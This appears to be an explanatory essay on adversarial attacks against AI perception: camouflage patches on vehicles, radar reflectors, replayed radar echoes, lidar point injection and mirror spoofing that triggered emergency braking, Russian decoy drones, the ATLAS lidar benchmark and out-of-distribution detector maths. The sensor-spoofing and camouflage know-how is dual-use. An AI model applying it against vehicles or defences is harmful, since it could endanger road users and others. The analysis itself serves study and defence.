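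An enemy vehicle's owner cannot edit the pixels in a drone's images, so the team also printed patches. They attached the patches to a Jeep and drove it through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. The team had full knowledge of the three detectors. Adding the patches digitally to images reduced detection to nearly zero. In the field, the patches interfered with the detectors at low altitude, and at 100 feet one Jeep appeared as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns clearly.

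Shrestha and colleagues give a simple formula for this loss of detail:

ρ = Rg / s

Here R is the number of pattern cells across the patch, s is the width of the patch in metres, g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers, and ρ is the number of pattern cells across one pixel. Their two-metre patch had 256 cells across it, and each pixel covered 5.6 cm, so ρ was about 7.2. The camera averages those cells together, and the patch is only about 36 pixels wide. If the same camera flies twice as high, the patch shrinks to about 18 pixels. A larger patch can compensate, but RAND estimated that it might have to be the size of a football field at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate.

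These results are now mainly of historical interest. None of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps, two were trained on satellite images of towns and cities, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even when it had no patch. RAND's argument about size applies better to a distant surveillance aircraft than to an attack drone, which flies towards its target and may come close enough to resolve the pattern.

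### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND also argued that even a very good patch would soon fail against video. If a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector finds it in the other 1%. At 30 frames a second, the average time between successful detections is

1 / (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues say that this would be enough for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track. They state in a note that their calculation assumes 30 frames a second and uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame would not make a miss in the next more likely.

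The assumption is doubtful because successive frames are only a thirtieth of a second apart. The vehicle has the same paint in both, and the angle, lighting, distance and background have barely changed. A detector normally gives the same output for the same input, so it will often make the same error on two nearly identical frames. Camera noise and vibration add some variation, but a patch that works from one position may keep working until the drone moves appreciably. In RAND's own field test, success depended strongly on altitude, which does not change at random from frame to frame.

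Correlation between errors changes how detections are spread over time, but not the long-run share of frames in which the detector finds the vehicle. The table compares independent errors with a deliberately extreme case, in which the detector finds the vehicle in either every frame of a ten-second stretch or none of them.

| | Independent frames | Ten-second stretches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of frames with a detection | 1% | 1% |
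| Average time between exposures | 3.3 seconds | About 17 minutes |
| Chance of staying hidden for one minute | About 1 in 70 million | 94% |

In the second case, one truck might cross the drone's field of view without a single detection, while another might be visible for ten seconds, long enough to start a track. Real video probably falls between the two cases, and finding out where would require complete recordings of many separate passes.

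Even if errors are independent from frame to frame, isolated detections may not be enough to track a truck. At 60 km/h, it travels about 56 metres in the average 3.3 seconds between detections, so the tracker could match a new box to the wrong vehicle in traffic. Many systems could avoid false tracks by requiring detections in two successive frames. At a 1% detection rate, the truck would meet that requirement on average only once every five to six minutes. Accepting single detections would expose the truck sooner but also let in more false detections.

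The 3.3-second figure is still useful because a patch has to work for as long as the drone has the target in view. A defender can't work out how long a patch will last from a success rate measured on separate photographs.

### Aerial patches since 2022

Newer field tests have produced effects above RAND's 100-foot limit. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patches on and around real cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). They had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which is an older design. A patch on the roof cut the detector's score for the presence of an object to between 20% and 34% of its normal value.

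Strips placed around the car worked best in digital tests, reducing the score by up to 85.5%, but the roof patch was more effective in physical tests, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility. Simulating weather while optimising the patches did not necessarily improve them. These reductions measure a loss of confidence, and the system misses the car only if the score falls below its threshold.

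Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed decals physically and detected no effect. The test was too weak to show whether the effect seen in simulation also occurs physically, because the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 13.3%, and the rate in simulation was 12.1%. Printing may not be the main obstacle. When the researchers restricted a pattern to colours measured from a real printer, it became more effective against three of six models that label every pixel, though less effective against two of the four detectors.

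Other researchers have covered the whole vehicle instead of adding a patch. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an optimised camouflage pattern succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the kind of AI model. The tests used real materials and a real camera, but the target was a 1:18 scale model of a car, so the results cannot show how the pattern would perform on a muddy, full-size truck seen through haze.

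### Changing a target's radar image

Paint makes little difference to synthetic aperture radar, which responds to the shape and material of surfaces. Fast Company mentions tests in which AI identified camouflaged Russian warships at Novorossiysk in radar images with more than 90% accuracy. To look different to radar, a vehicle has to reflect more or less energy, or have other reflective objects near it.

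A corner reflector is a cheap way to add energy. It is a set of plates at right angles that sends radar pulses back towards the sensor and appears as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues simulated its effect on a detector that locates and identifies ten types of military vehicle. Mean average precision, which combines how well a detector finds objects with how well it identifies them, fell from 57% to 32% when they added a reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect, so the loss depended on the bright spots being on the vehicles.

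Retraining on images with centred reflectors restored the score to 56%, so the vehicles' own echoes evidently still contained enough information to identify them. RAND therefore considered reflectors a poor way to hide, especially because bright spots attract attention and may prompt the defender to send a camera. But the test used the same kind of reflector in the same position before and after retraining, so it did not show that the retrained detector could handle new arrangements, the kind of variation that defeated KataGo's defences.

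In later simulations, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, optimised the positions and orientations of reflectors to work even if the attacker did not know the direction of the radar. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, they caused errors in 69.1% of cases. They also point out that people find radar images hard to interpret, so an attacker has less need to be subtle. This weakens RAND's objection where analysts rely heavily on software, though a bright spot could still trigger a simpler automatic check.

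All of this evidence comes from simulation. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar recognition system. Reducing a vehicle's echo also has practical problems. RAND judged radar-absorbing paint too expensive for most ground vehicles, and a vehicle that hides in the radar shadow of a hill or building becomes visible if the sensor moves to another side.

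### Is simple concealment more practical?

RAND bases part of its case for simple methods on an experiment with a system that identifies speakers. The system was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings. An optimised attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison somewhat favours the simple methods, because the researchers had optimised the attack against a system that transcribes speech, not one that identifies speakers.

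For vehicles, the usual alternatives are branches, netting and specialised camouflage covers. They require no knowledge of the detector and can hide a vehicle from people as well as software. However, they may hinder only part of the software's task. In the close, ground-level test photographs in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage generally remain clearly visible. The main difficulty is telling similar types apart, because the covers obscure the details that distinguish one tank or howitzer from another. That may be enough for a commander who wants to conceal which unit has arrived.

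The evidence since 2022 still supports RAND's preference for simple concealment when the observer is far away or uses several kinds of sensor. The evidence is less decisive when the observer is a low-flying drone that relies on an ordinary camera, particularly if its detector resembles a public model that the attacker can study. Woo and Lee's results come closest to this case, but they had complete knowledge of the detector, which a military attacker would rarely have.

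An army may also be able to combine the two approaches. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many optimised patterns are conspicuous or use colours that are hard to reproduce in real fabrics. It instead builds patterns from a fixed palette, so that they look more like existing military camouflage, and tests whether they transfer between four generations of YOLO detectors. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), human judges consistently rated the optimised vehicle patterns as stealthier than those of earlier methods. If such patterns work on full-size vehicles, an army could print them on the covers it already uses and confuse a detector without making its trucks more visible to people.

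## Making a false signal look genuine

A striped truck may escape detection because it looks unlike anything in a drone's training data. An adversary can also present a false input that looks just like the training data, such as a careful replica of an ordinary green truck. OOD detectors offer little protection against a good imitation because they flag inputs that look unfamiliar.

If replicas produce the same distribution of sensor readings as real trucks, an OOD detector flags both equally often. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate, meaning it flags 5% of real trucks, therefore misses 95% of replicas. A stricter threshold catches more replicas but flags an equal share of real trucks, so the detector's AUROC for this task is 0.5, the same as guessing.

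The replicas still come from a different source than the training examples. P(X), the distribution of inputs, is the same, but P(Y|X) has changed because the correct label for these readings is now "decoy", not "truck". An OOD detector receives only X, so it cannot detect the change. Real replicas are imperfect, and the chance of catching one depends on which measurements the adversary has falsified.

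### What the adversary falsifies

A physical decoy, such as a plywood truck with a radar reflector inside, can deceive a classifier even though the sensors measure it accurately. The camera correctly records the light from the decoy's surface, and the radar correctly measures the energy the reflector sends back. The classifier misidentifies the decoy because such readings normally come from a real truck. According to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence organisation, ground decoys closely resemble real equipment at the distances from which drones observe. Drone operators have responded by checking objects with several sensors, analysing their behaviour and comparing them with databases.

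A replayed radar echo falsifies time. Radar calculates an object's distance from the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo:

distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2

If an adversary's device records a radar's pulse and sends back a copy one microsecond late, the radar places an object 150 metres beyond the device. The copy looks like a genuine echo, so the tracker receives an ordinary detection where nothing exists. In principle, enough coordinated false echoes could also make a nonexistent vehicle appear in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image.

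A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and false signals make those times wrong. A drone's camera images remain genuine, so its classifier may identify a truck correctly while the system reports the truck in the wrong place. An OOD detector that examines the images will not detect the false signals.

Jamming is cruder than imitation because it only drowns out the real signals, and a receiver can often detect that it has lost reception. Ukraine's Lima system jammed Russian Kinzhal missiles and caused them to miss by a wide margin, according to Welsch (2026) in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. This is evidence of how effective jamming can be, but not of successful imitation.

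Lidar records a scene as a cloud of points, each marking a surface that reflected a laser pulse. In point injection, an adversary sends laser pulses to the sensor, which then records points where there is no surface. In point removal, interfering pulses disrupt the real reflections, so the object detector receives no points where a vehicle stands.

An adversary can also falsify lidar data without sending any pulses. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, did this with mirrors. Lidar software assumes that a pulse travelled in a straight line, so when a mirror redirects the pulse to another surface and back, the sensor reports a distance of

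d = d₁ + d₂

Here d₁ is the distance from the sensor to the mirror, and d₂ is the distance from the mirror to the surface. If the mirror is 10 metres from the sensor and a wall is 6 metres from the mirror, the wall appears to be 16 metres away, behind the mirror. In tests on a vehicle running Autoware, a full set of self-driving software, such false points caused false detections and emergency braking. A mirror can also hide an object by diverting the pulses that would have hit it.

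A false reading has to survive the later stages of a system to have such effects. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how errors pass from one stage to the next. They judge it difficult to make a modern lidar report a phantom car directly in front of a vehicle, and consider a moving phantom at medium range more practical. If the injection fails in some scans, the tracker can fill the gaps, and the software that predicts other vehicles' movements may then calculate a collision.

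### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia launches large numbers of cheap decoys alongside armed Shahed drones in its air attacks on Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two of them, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back towards its source. The echo is similar enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat the decoy as a threat.

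Russia developed the plan in late 2022 under the name Operation False Target, according to an Associated Press investigation summarised in Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*. Unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine at the time of the investigation.

More recent estimates are mostly lower. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put the share of decoys at 40% in October 2025 (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026) gives 35% for April 2026, or about 2,300 of the 6,583 long-range drones launched, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35% to 40% for large attacks. Maurin's figure of 50%, which he attributes to media reports, looks too high for 2026. All these figures depend on someone distinguishing decoys from armed drones.

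Decoys increase the number of targets that defenders must engage. If a share d of the incoming drones are decoys and defenders cannot tell them from armed ones, they have to engage 1 / (1 − d) drones for each armed one. This is about 1.5 when d is 35%, and 2 when d is 50%. Ignoring doubtful targets would be dangerous, because when d is 35%, nearly two out of three drones are armed.

The decoys' financial effect depends on what the defenders fire at them. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $500,000 missile therefore costs at least fifty times as much as the decoy it destroys. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy. Cheap interceptors can remove much of the decoys' financial advantage even if defenders never learn to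 recognise the decoys.

Recognising a decoy has also become less useful, because a drone correctly classified as a Gerbera may still be armed. The Ukrainian spokesman warned that decoys can carry explosives, and in November 2026 Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* reported on the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead.

After Russia began fitting some Shaheds with real R-60 air-to-air missiles in late 2025, it put mock-ups on others to intimidate Ukrainian aircraft and attract interceptors, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. The mock-ups could have this effect only because the defenders already feared the real missiles.

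An imitation can also become outdated when the original changes. The newer jet-powered Geran-4 is about three times as fast as the propeller-driven Shahed and can fly much higher, according to Welsch, so a slow decoy with the right radar echo does not resemble it in flight. Jet-powered drones made up nearly 60% of those launched from 22 to 28 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine shot down or electronically suppressed 91% of the other drones, which included ordinary Shaheds and decoys.

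These figures describe air defence as a whole and do not isolate the effect on AI. Maurin argues that militaries should now aim deception at the enemy's entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He did observe deception work on people near Pokrovsk in January 2025, when Russian soldiers intercepted his fake radio call and came out of a bunker to check a trench.

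Maurin expects a new imitation to work best at first, since a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to label a known fake. Unlike in OOD detection, the developer adds "decoy" as a class and trains the classifier to separate decoys from real targets. This requires confirmed examples and a sensor that records some difference between them.

### The ATLAS benchmark

Simulated attacks on lidar provide more direct evidence about AI. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine object detectors for self-driving cars. They took 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the public Waymo Open Dataset and made twelve falsified versions of each, six with injected points and six with removed points, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds. The attacks switch on and off every 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds, so roughly half of the scans are unaltered.

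The simulation injects a false vehicle by copying the points a lidar recorded from a real, labelled vehicle. It places them in another scene ahead of the moving car and adjusts their intensity to suit the distance. It then follows each laser beam, so that false points behind a real wall disappear and false points in front of the wall hide it. The false vehicle either keeps a constant distance from the car or stays in one spot while the car approaches. Both kinds have easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder ones contain more points.

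To remove a real vehicle, the simulation follows it and deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a wedge of the scene around it. The attack's chance of working in each scan depends on the distance to the vehicle, and the simulation takes these rates from earlier experiments with real equipment.

An injection counts as successful if the object detector draws a box whose overlap score with the phantom is at least 0.7. A removal counts as successful if no box reaches that score with the real vehicle. This rule probably understates the danger of injection, because it excludes false cars that the detector places slightly wrong. It may also overstate the effect of removal, since a real car counts as hidden even if the detector finds it but places it slightly wrong.

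The table shows results for hard phantoms at a fixed spot and for removal from the widest wedge. Accuracy is mean average precision on unaltered scans.

| Object detector | Scans combined | Accuracy score | Phantoms detected | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
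| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that were better at resisting removal were generally worse at resisting injection. Zhang, Panse and colleagues ranked the nine models on both and found a strong negative correlation (R² = 0.87). They associate this with accuracy, because models that score higher on unaltered scans tend to miss fewer real vehicles but detect more phantom vehicles.

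The number of scans a detector combines seems to matter more than its accuracy. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f but uses one scan instead of eight, and it detected 37% of the phantoms, while MSF-8f detected 54%. Among the four single-scan models that use only lidar, the trend with accuracy is small, with phantom detections rising from 32% for the least accurate model to 37% for the most accurate, and missed vehicles falling from 77% to 71%. The nine models provide less evidence than nine independent designs would, because MSF and PTT both start from boxes proposed by CenterPoint-4f.

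When the simulation deleted every point in the wedge, all nine detectors missed at least 94% of the targeted vehicles. By contrast, phantoms with the fewest points fooled the detectors only 7% to 23% of the time.

For most detectors and types of injection, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7, so a simple confidence threshold would not have removed them. Unlike the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, these inputs contain the shape of a real car, so a normally trained detector should give them high confidence.

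Combining scans gave limited protection because the detectors relied mainly on the latest scan. In one removal test, CenterPoint-4f missed the target about 47% of the time when only the latest of its four scans was false, and about 90% when all four were. When the latest scan was genuine and the other three were false, the rate fell to about 15%. The models therefore recover quickly when an attack ends, but earlier genuine scans do little to prevent an error when one begins.

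LoGoNet also used camera images, which showed no phantom cars because the attack altered only the lidar data. It still detected 37% of the phantoms. It uses images to enrich the lidar data and does not explicitly check whether the two agree.

### Why better detectors accept more phantoms

The way developers train these models may be part of the explanation. A recorded street often contains only a few vehicles, so developers commonly copy the lidar points of labelled vehicles from one scene and paste them into others. This technique, called ground-truth sampling, is a form of training augmentation (creating extra training examples by altering existing ones). It usually improves accuracy on ordinary scans.

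Pasting vehicles into training scenes is also very similar to point injection. Training rewards the network for detecting many cars that were never in the scene. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suggest that injected cars therefore appear in-distribution to the network.

They tested a possible remedy called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), which estimates where objects should be before the main detector runs and filters out points that do not fit. They trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data. LOT made removal less successful in all six tests, though only by 0.03 to 4.6 percentage points. It made injection more successful in five of six tests, by up to 5.7 points.

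The team takes this as support for the training explanation. The attack affected single scans and LOT filtered them before detection, so errors accumulating over time were unlikely to be the cause. But the team did not test the explanation directly by training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles.

A simpler explanation also fits the results. The phantom consists of a real car's lidar points, so a detector that misses fewer real cars should also miss fewer copies of them. LOT raised PHiM's accuracy score on unaltered scans from 49.0 to 54.3, and this improvement alone could have increased phantom detections. If so, removing pasted vehicles from training would only partly solve the problem and might make the detector less accurate.

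LOT was also poorly suited to detecting a car that suddenly appeared. It predicted each part of a scan from neighbouring parts of the same scan, so it could not check whether the space had been empty a moment before.

All these attacks were simulated, and the team notes that experiments with real equipment still have to confirm how the detectors compare. The benchmark shows that object detectors often accept replayed cars. A separate OOD detector would probably accept them too, because they resemble the training data, but the benchmark did not include one.

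### Traces that a false signal can leave

A false lidar pulse may match a genuine one in some respects but not others. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) describes some newer lidars that vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern. An adversary who cannot predict the timing will produce points at scattered distances instead of the outline of a car, and an OOD detector could flag those points as unfamiliar. If the pattern is wrong, the sensor can reject the pulse before it becomes a point. Neither check excludes false points from a mirror, because the mirror returns the sensor's own pulses.

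Points recorded behind a phantom car can also reveal that it is fake. A real car blocks the laser, so lidar records no surfaces directly behind it, but a crude injection may leave the road there visible. ATLAS removes this clue by deleting the points that a real car would have hidden. Ground-truth sampling may make the clue harder for a network to use, because the cars it pastes into training scans can also have visible surfaces behind them and are still labeled "car".

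Removal leaves a gap in the point cloud, and an OOD detector that examines only boxed objects will miss that gap. A check on the entire scan could flag it, but open sky also returns no pulses, so checking for gaps alone would sometimes raise false alarms. Mirrors can make the gap less obvious. In one arrangement that Yahia and colleagues describe, the diverted pulses make the road ahead appear clear.

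Radar can measure an object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency and from the object's changing distance. If an adversary makes a replayed signal look like an approaching object by altering only its delay, the two speeds disagree, which can reveal the replay. A replay that alters delay and frequency consistently avoids this mismatch.

False navigation signals are easiest to notice when the reported position suddenly jumps. A slow drift may stay within normal reception error, and every position along it can look normal. A drone's images also look normal, but the landscape in them gradually stops matching the map at the reported position. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that scores images and positions separately will miss this mismatch, because only the combination is unfamiliar. Lidar data can similarly be compared with readings from inertial sensors, which measure a vehicle's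 own motion.

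## How an out-of-distribution detector scores an input

Engineers can add many OOD detectors to a finished classifier without retraining it, so the labels it assigns don't change. These detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some need only the classifier's raw score for each class, others use values computed inside the network, and a few rely on a separate model of what ordinary images look like.

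### From a score to an alarm

Nearly all detectors follow the same rule, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the field's main benchmark, write roughly as follows:

flag x if S(x) ≥ t

Here S(x) is the unfamiliarity score of image x, and t is the threshold. To set the threshold, a developer scores ordinary images held out of training. Training images would make the threshold too strict, because the network usually fits them more closely than new ones. For a system in use, *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. The detector then flags 5% of the held-out images and should flag about 5% of new ordinary images, provided they come from the same source. The developer needs no unfamiliar images, which helps when nobody knows what an enemy will display.

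The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar images it flags. Suppose four ordinary images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unfamiliar images score 4, 5 and 7. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector flags all three unfamiliar images and one ordinary image. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then flags only one unfamiliar image.

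AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds. These images form 12 pairs of one ordinary and one unfamiliar image. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A detector with a good AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold its user has chosen.

The 5% false alarm rate is a statistical convention with no special meaning for targeting. Researchers use it to compare detectors at the same setting, and they can estimate it from a fairly small test set. With 1,000 held-out images, 50 score above the threshold, and the true false alarm rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. At a 0.1% rate, the threshold would depend on a single image. But a detector that flags 5% of ordinary frames from a camera at 30 frames a second would raise 90 false alarms a minute, so a military user might need a much lower rate and a much larger set of held-out images.

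Papers often report a figure called FPR95, which has two meanings. Gursoy and Mansard choose the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images and report the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged at that threshold. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, describe a threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary images, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector also accepts.

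The choice probably explains why published results for the simplest score on CIFAR-100 differ so much. *RankOOD* (2026), which uses OpenOOD's results for comparison, reports an FPR95 of 55% on near-OOD images, while Krumpl and colleagues report 77%, although the AUROC is 0.80 in both cases. The higher figure is more useful to an operator because it means that a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would miss about three quarters of these unfamiliar images.

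### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest detector reuses the classifier's confidence. It takes the largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity:

S(x) = 1 − max p_k

This score, known as maximum softmax probability, takes almost no extra computation because the classifier has already calculated the probabilities. It works when the classifier spreads probability across several classes for unfamiliar images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) still considered it highly competitive, though they object that uncertainty about a label is different from unfamiliarity.

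Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, and the energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −log(e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_K))

The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest raw score when that score is far above the others. Familiar images tend to produce at least one high raw score and therefore a very negative energy. The detector rates an image as more unfamiliar when its energy is nearer zero or above it.

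Suppose the truck, car and bus classifier gives one image raw scores of 9, 3 and 2, and another image 2, −4 and −5.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw scores | 9, 3, 2 | 2, −4, −5 |
| Sum of exponentials | 8,130.6 | 7.414 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Energy | −9.0 | −2.0 |

The two images have the same maximum softmax probability, so a detector based on confidence cannot separate them. The second image's energy is 7 higher because each of its raw scores is 7 lower. If 95% of held-out ordinary images had energies below −5, an energy detector would accept the first image and flag the second. This works only because the classifier gives ordinary images high raw scores, which depends on how the developer trained it.

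The energy score is also quick to compute. In Gursoy and Mansard's timing test on CIFAR-10, a complete run took 26.9 seconds with energy and 25.6 seconds with maximum softmax probability.

Several newer scores adjust this approach. GEN uses a generalised form of entropy, which measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes. ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the values in one of the network's last layers before calculating the energy. ReAct caps unusually large values because a few of them can be enough to make an unfamiliar input look familiar. These changes depend on how values in that layer are usually distributed, so a setting that suits one type of network may not suit another.

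### Distances between features

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces raw scores. A typical network has hundreds or thousands of features, and images that it treats as similar have similar features. A detector can therefore measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how the features normally vary. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within the classes and which features rise and fall together. The score of an image with features z is its squared distance from the nearest class:

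S(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features. Trucks have average features (10, 10) and buses have (20, 10). Within each class, both features have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3, so they usually rise together:

Σ = [4 3; 3 4]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/7) [4 −3; −3 4]

If an image differs from a class average by a in the first feature and b in the second, its squared distance from that class is

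(4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7

An image with features (12, 12) differs from the average truck by (2, 2), so its squared distance is (16 − 24 + 16) / 7, or about 1.1. An image with features (12, 8) differs by (2, −2), so its squared distance is (16 + 24 + 16) / 7, or 8. Both images are much closer to the average truck than to the average bus, from which their squared distances are about 53 and 25, respectively.

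The two images are equally far from the average truck in a straight line. The second gets a much higher score because one of its features is high while the other is low, which is rare among trucks. If the trucks' features follow a normal distribution, only 5% of trucks have a squared distance above 6.0. A detector with that threshold would accept the first image and flag the second.

Real features do not exactly follow a normal distribution, which is one reason to set the threshold using held-out images rather than theory. Scoring an image takes fairly little computation because the developer can calculate the averages and the matrix in advance. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured from the image to the average of all the training images, so that variation common to every class counts for less.

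A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance to the k-th closest one:

S(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Rainey and colleagues used this kind of detector, with k = 1, on radar images. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The method can represent a class that forms several separate groups, such as trucks seen from the front and from the side. A Mahalanobis detector describes such a class with one average, which may not resemble any of the groups.

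The drawback is that the detector has to store and search all those features. The run that took about 26 seconds with the simplest scores took 380 seconds with nearest neighbours. Gursoy and Mansard put the storage for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes, depending on the network. This would be a serious burden on a small drone, but a military reference library can be much smaller. At the same storage per image, the 9,200 radar images on which Shaya trained each network would need roughly 30 to 110 megabytes.

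Both methods usually take their features from the end of the network, where the numbers mostly reflect differences between the known classes. Earlier layers respond more to texture, edges and the character of the image, which may reveal a change of sensor or scene. Krumpl and colleagues combine features from several depths in a detector called PRISM. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, and then multiplies two quantities:

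S(x) = d²(x) × ‖r(x)‖²

The first, d²(x), is the squared Mahalanobis distance along those main directions. The second is the squared length of r(x), the part of the image's features that the main directions do not capture. PRISM added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

### Models of ordinary images

A generative model learns to represent or produce images like those in its training data. Some of these models can calculate a density p(x), which says how probable an image is under the training distribution, so a natural unfamiliarity score is

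S(x) = −log p(x)

If one class's features follow a normal distribution, −log p is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank images in the same order. A generative model is trained to estimate the density of whole images, which is much harder.

Other models score an image by trying to rebuild it. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs it as an image x̂. If it has trained only on ordinary images, it should do worse on unfamiliar ones, and the size of the error becomes the score:

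S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Scoring by reconstruction error requires no class labels, and a map of the errors can show which part of the image is unusual. Many of the reconstruction methods cited in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) come from medical scanning, where the location of an abnormality matters. However, the developer has to train a second model, and the system has to run it on every image.

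Scoring inputs by density can fail because generative models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones, as Li, Lu and colleagues note. Zhang, Yang and colleagues left generative methods out of OpenOOD v1.5 because they were generally less competitive and had not yet worked on a collection as large as ImageNet.

### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. The developer adds a set of unfamiliar images to the training data and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees them. For an ordinary image x with correct label y and an outlier x′, training reduces

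−log p_y(x) − (w / K) × (log p_1(x′) + ... + log p_K(x′))

The first part is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second penalizes confidence about outliers, and w controls its weight. If the raw scores of 9, 3 and 2 belonged to an outlier, the second penalty would be about 4.3 before weighting. Equal probabilities would reduce it to its minimum of log 3, or about 1.1. After training, the detector can still score inputs by maximum softmax probability.

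Training with outliers takes more computation, but scoring an image takes no longer. Choosing the outliers is difficult. When Hein and colleagues used noise as the outliers, their network stayed overconfident about photographs of unfamiliar objects.

In benchmark tests, outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection more on CIFAR-100 than on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC was 0.80 for an ordinary network scored by maximum softmax probability and 0.88 with outlier exposure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this gain to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the two test collections. On the ImageNet subset, near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.83 to 0.85, and far-OOD AUROC fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89.

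*RankOOD* improves detection without training on outliers. It trains a network to rank all the classes in a fixed order for each label. For every image labelled "airplane", for example, the network should put the same class second, the same class third, and so on. Unfamiliar images are less likely to reproduce the whole order. This method raised near-OOD AUROC on the ImageNet subset to 0.85, about the same as outlier exposure.

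### Comparing images with words

Vision-language models learn from images and their captions. CLIP, a widely used example, converts an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. A developer can use it to build a classifier from the class names alone, which compares the image with "truck", "car" and "bus". The detector can then apply softmax to the similarities and use the largest probability as the score, as before.

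Another approach adds words for things outside the list, known as negative labels or negative texts. If v is the image's list of numbers and u_j is that of word j, the detector calculates

S(x) = 1 − (sum of e^(v·u_j / T) over the class names) / (sum of e^(v·u_j / T) over all the words)

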